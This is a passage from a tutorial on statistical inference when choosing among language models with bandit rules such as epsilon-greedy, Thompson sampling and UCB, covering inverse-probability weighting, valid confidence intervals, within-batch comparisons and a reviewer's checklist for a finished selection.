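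*Inverse-probability weighting*, the idea behind correcting a judge with human checks, uses all the rounds. It divides each score by the probability that the rule had of choosing that model at that moment:

estimate for B = (1/T) · sum over the rounds that used B of (score / probability of choosing B).

With ε = 0.1 and four models, a model that is not leading is chosen with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025, so each of its scores is weighted by 1/0.025 = 40. Each of the leader's scores is weighted by 1/0.925, or about 1.08. If A leads for all 10,000 requests, B gets about 250 evaluations and 195 successes. B's weighted total is 195 × 40 = 7,800, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.78, the same as its success rate of 195/250.

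The estimate is correct on average, but noisy. If B happens to get 275 evaluations instead of 250, with the same success rate, the estimate rises to 0.86. Its variance is about 4.5 times that of the plain average, so its standard error is 0.055 instead of 0.026.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, describe two improvements. The first starts from a guess m of B's success rate, based only on earlier rounds, and applies the weight only to the difference between the score and the guess. Each round then contributes

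m + (score − m) / probability

if it used B, and m if it did not. A poor guess, like a poor judge, adds noise but no bias. With a good one, an extra 25 evaluations of B hardly change the estimate.

The second improvement gives less weight to rounds in which B was unlikely to be chosen. One version multiplies each round's contribution by the square root of B's probability in that round, then divides the total by the sum of these square roots. This introduces a small bias that shrinks in long runs.

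The table gives approximate standard errors for B's success rate after 10,000 requests, taking the changes of leader as given.

| Method | A leads throughout | B leads for the first half, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| Random rounds only | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Simple weighting | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| Weighting with a guess | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Weighting with a guess and square roots | 0.026 | 0.007 |

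In the second case, B gets about 4,625 evaluations while it leads and 125 afterwards. Weighting with a guess still counts each of those 125 scores 40 times, so a few of them can move the estimate noticeably. The square roots reduce the influence of those scores and recover nearly all the precision of the plain average.

None of these methods removes the winner's inflation, because luck still helps decide which of the four unbiased estimates is highest. After 10,000 requests, the inflation hardly matters for a leader with 9,000 evaluations, but it matters if the chooser picks the winner from the 250 random rounds per model.

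### Why known probabilities help

Epsilon-greedy's selection probabilities follow from the exploration rate and the leader at the time. The program should still record them with every request, because they change when models tie for the lead or the exploration rate falls. For example, if two of the four models share the lead at ε = 0.1, each has a probability of 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475.

Thompson sampling also chooses at random, but the chooser has to estimate each model's probability of being chosen, for example by repeating the draws a few thousand times from the same record. These probabilities can become very small. In the 500-request tally used earlier to compare the rules, D's probability was below 1%, so its scores would have weights above 100.

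UCB has no usable weights because, except in ties, it chooses one model with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, and no weighting can recover what an excluded model would have scored. The always-valid bounds used above for elimination work with UCB, as Hadad and colleagues point out for a related method, but they are much wider than ordinary intervals.

UCB1 also has an advantage in long runs. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, explain that the number of times it uses each arm settles close to a predictable value, after which ordinary confidence intervals around the plain averages are valid. They prove that this fails for MOSS and eight other UCB rules, most of them designed for lower worst-case regret. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) studies how to modify Thompson sampling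 to give it the same stability. Epsilon-greedy's advantage is therefore greatest in short and medium runs, where the counts may not have settled.

### Intervals that hold

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the number of evaluations doesn't depend on the scores. Epsilon-greedy at a fixed rate breaks this assumption, but the violation is nearly harmless once the leader stops changing. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that the selection probabilities settle if one arm is strictly better than the rest. Hadad and colleagues object that this happens only after the rule has identified the best arm, and that many experiments end soon afterwards. Their objection applies to the running example, where A and B can exchange the lead for thousands of requests.

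Ordinary confidence intervals for the difference between two arms are least reliable when the arms are tied or nearly tied, which is when a reviewer needs them to judge whether A is really better than B. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that when two arms are equally good and scores arrive in a few large batches, these intervals can fail however large the batches are. This holds for epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and UCB, even when every arm keeps a minimum probability of being chosen. Chance differences in the early batches determine which arm gets most of the later traffic, so the split never becomes predictable. Near-ties cause similar trouble in samples of realistic size.

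One solution is to compare the two arms within each batch, divide each difference by its standard error, add up the results and divide the sum by the square root of the number of batches. If the arms are equal, the final value approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Comparing models within each batch also protects against changes in the requests. Suppose A and B are equally good. Both succeed on 70% of requests in the first week and 90% in the second, when the requests are easier. Each week has 1,000 requests. The rule splits them equally in the first week and sends 90% of them to A in the second.

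| | A's successes | B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Second week | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 |
| Both weeks | 1,160 of 1,400 (83%) | 440 of 600 (73%) |

The plain averages show a ten-point gap between two identical models, while the weekly comparisons correctly show none. Averages over only the random rounds also avoid this error if the exploration rate is constant, because every model then gets the same share of those rounds each week.

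For a run without such changes, the weighted estimates with square roots also give valid intervals, provided the sample size is fixed in advance and the selection probabilities don't fall too fast. In simulations by Hadad and colleagues with three arms and a form of Thompson sampling, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Ordinary intervals contained it much too rarely when the arms were equal or nearly equal. The plain average often had a smaller error than the weighted estimate, so it is still a reasonable single estimate.

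A falling exploration rate can remove these guarantees. In a two-arm setting with request features, *Statistical Inference for Online Decision-Making* proves that ordinary estimates have a normal distribution in long runs if n · ε_n² grows without limit. A fixed rate meets this condition, and so does Slivkins's schedule, which falls as 1/∛n. A rate of 1/√n does not, because n · ε_n² stays at 1, but it falls slowly enough for the weighted intervals. The 1/n schedule of Auer and colleagues falls too fast for either. For cases where the model that predicts scores from features is wrong, the same paper recommends inverse-probability weights and an exploration rate that never reaches zero.

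The reviewer may want to judge the rule itself, for example whether it earned more reward than always using B would have. For this, *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* proposes fitting a simulator to the log and running the rule in that simulator. The resulting interval accounts for uncertainty in the simulator and needs no inverse-probability weights.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can check a finished selection as follows:

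1. Count the evaluations of every model, and note when they took place. A rival with 25 evaluations has a standard error of about 0.08, so a deficit of 0.04 is no reason to reject it. If the mix of requests changed during the run, compare the models within each period.
2. Check that the log gives the selection probability for every request, recorded when the rule made the choice, and marks the random rounds. Without these, nobody can reconstruct the weights reliably.
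3. Find out when the chooser fixed the stopping rule. It should be a set number of requests or a test designed for repeated checks, written down before the first result. Stopping at the first significant difference produces too many false alarms.
4. Ask how many models and prompts were in the running, including those dropped early. The more there were, the more the winner's original score is likely to be inflated.
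5. Confirm that the winner and its closest rival answered new questions after the choice was final, and that the reported scores come from this retest. Check some of these scores by hand, because a retest by the same biased judge repeats its errors.
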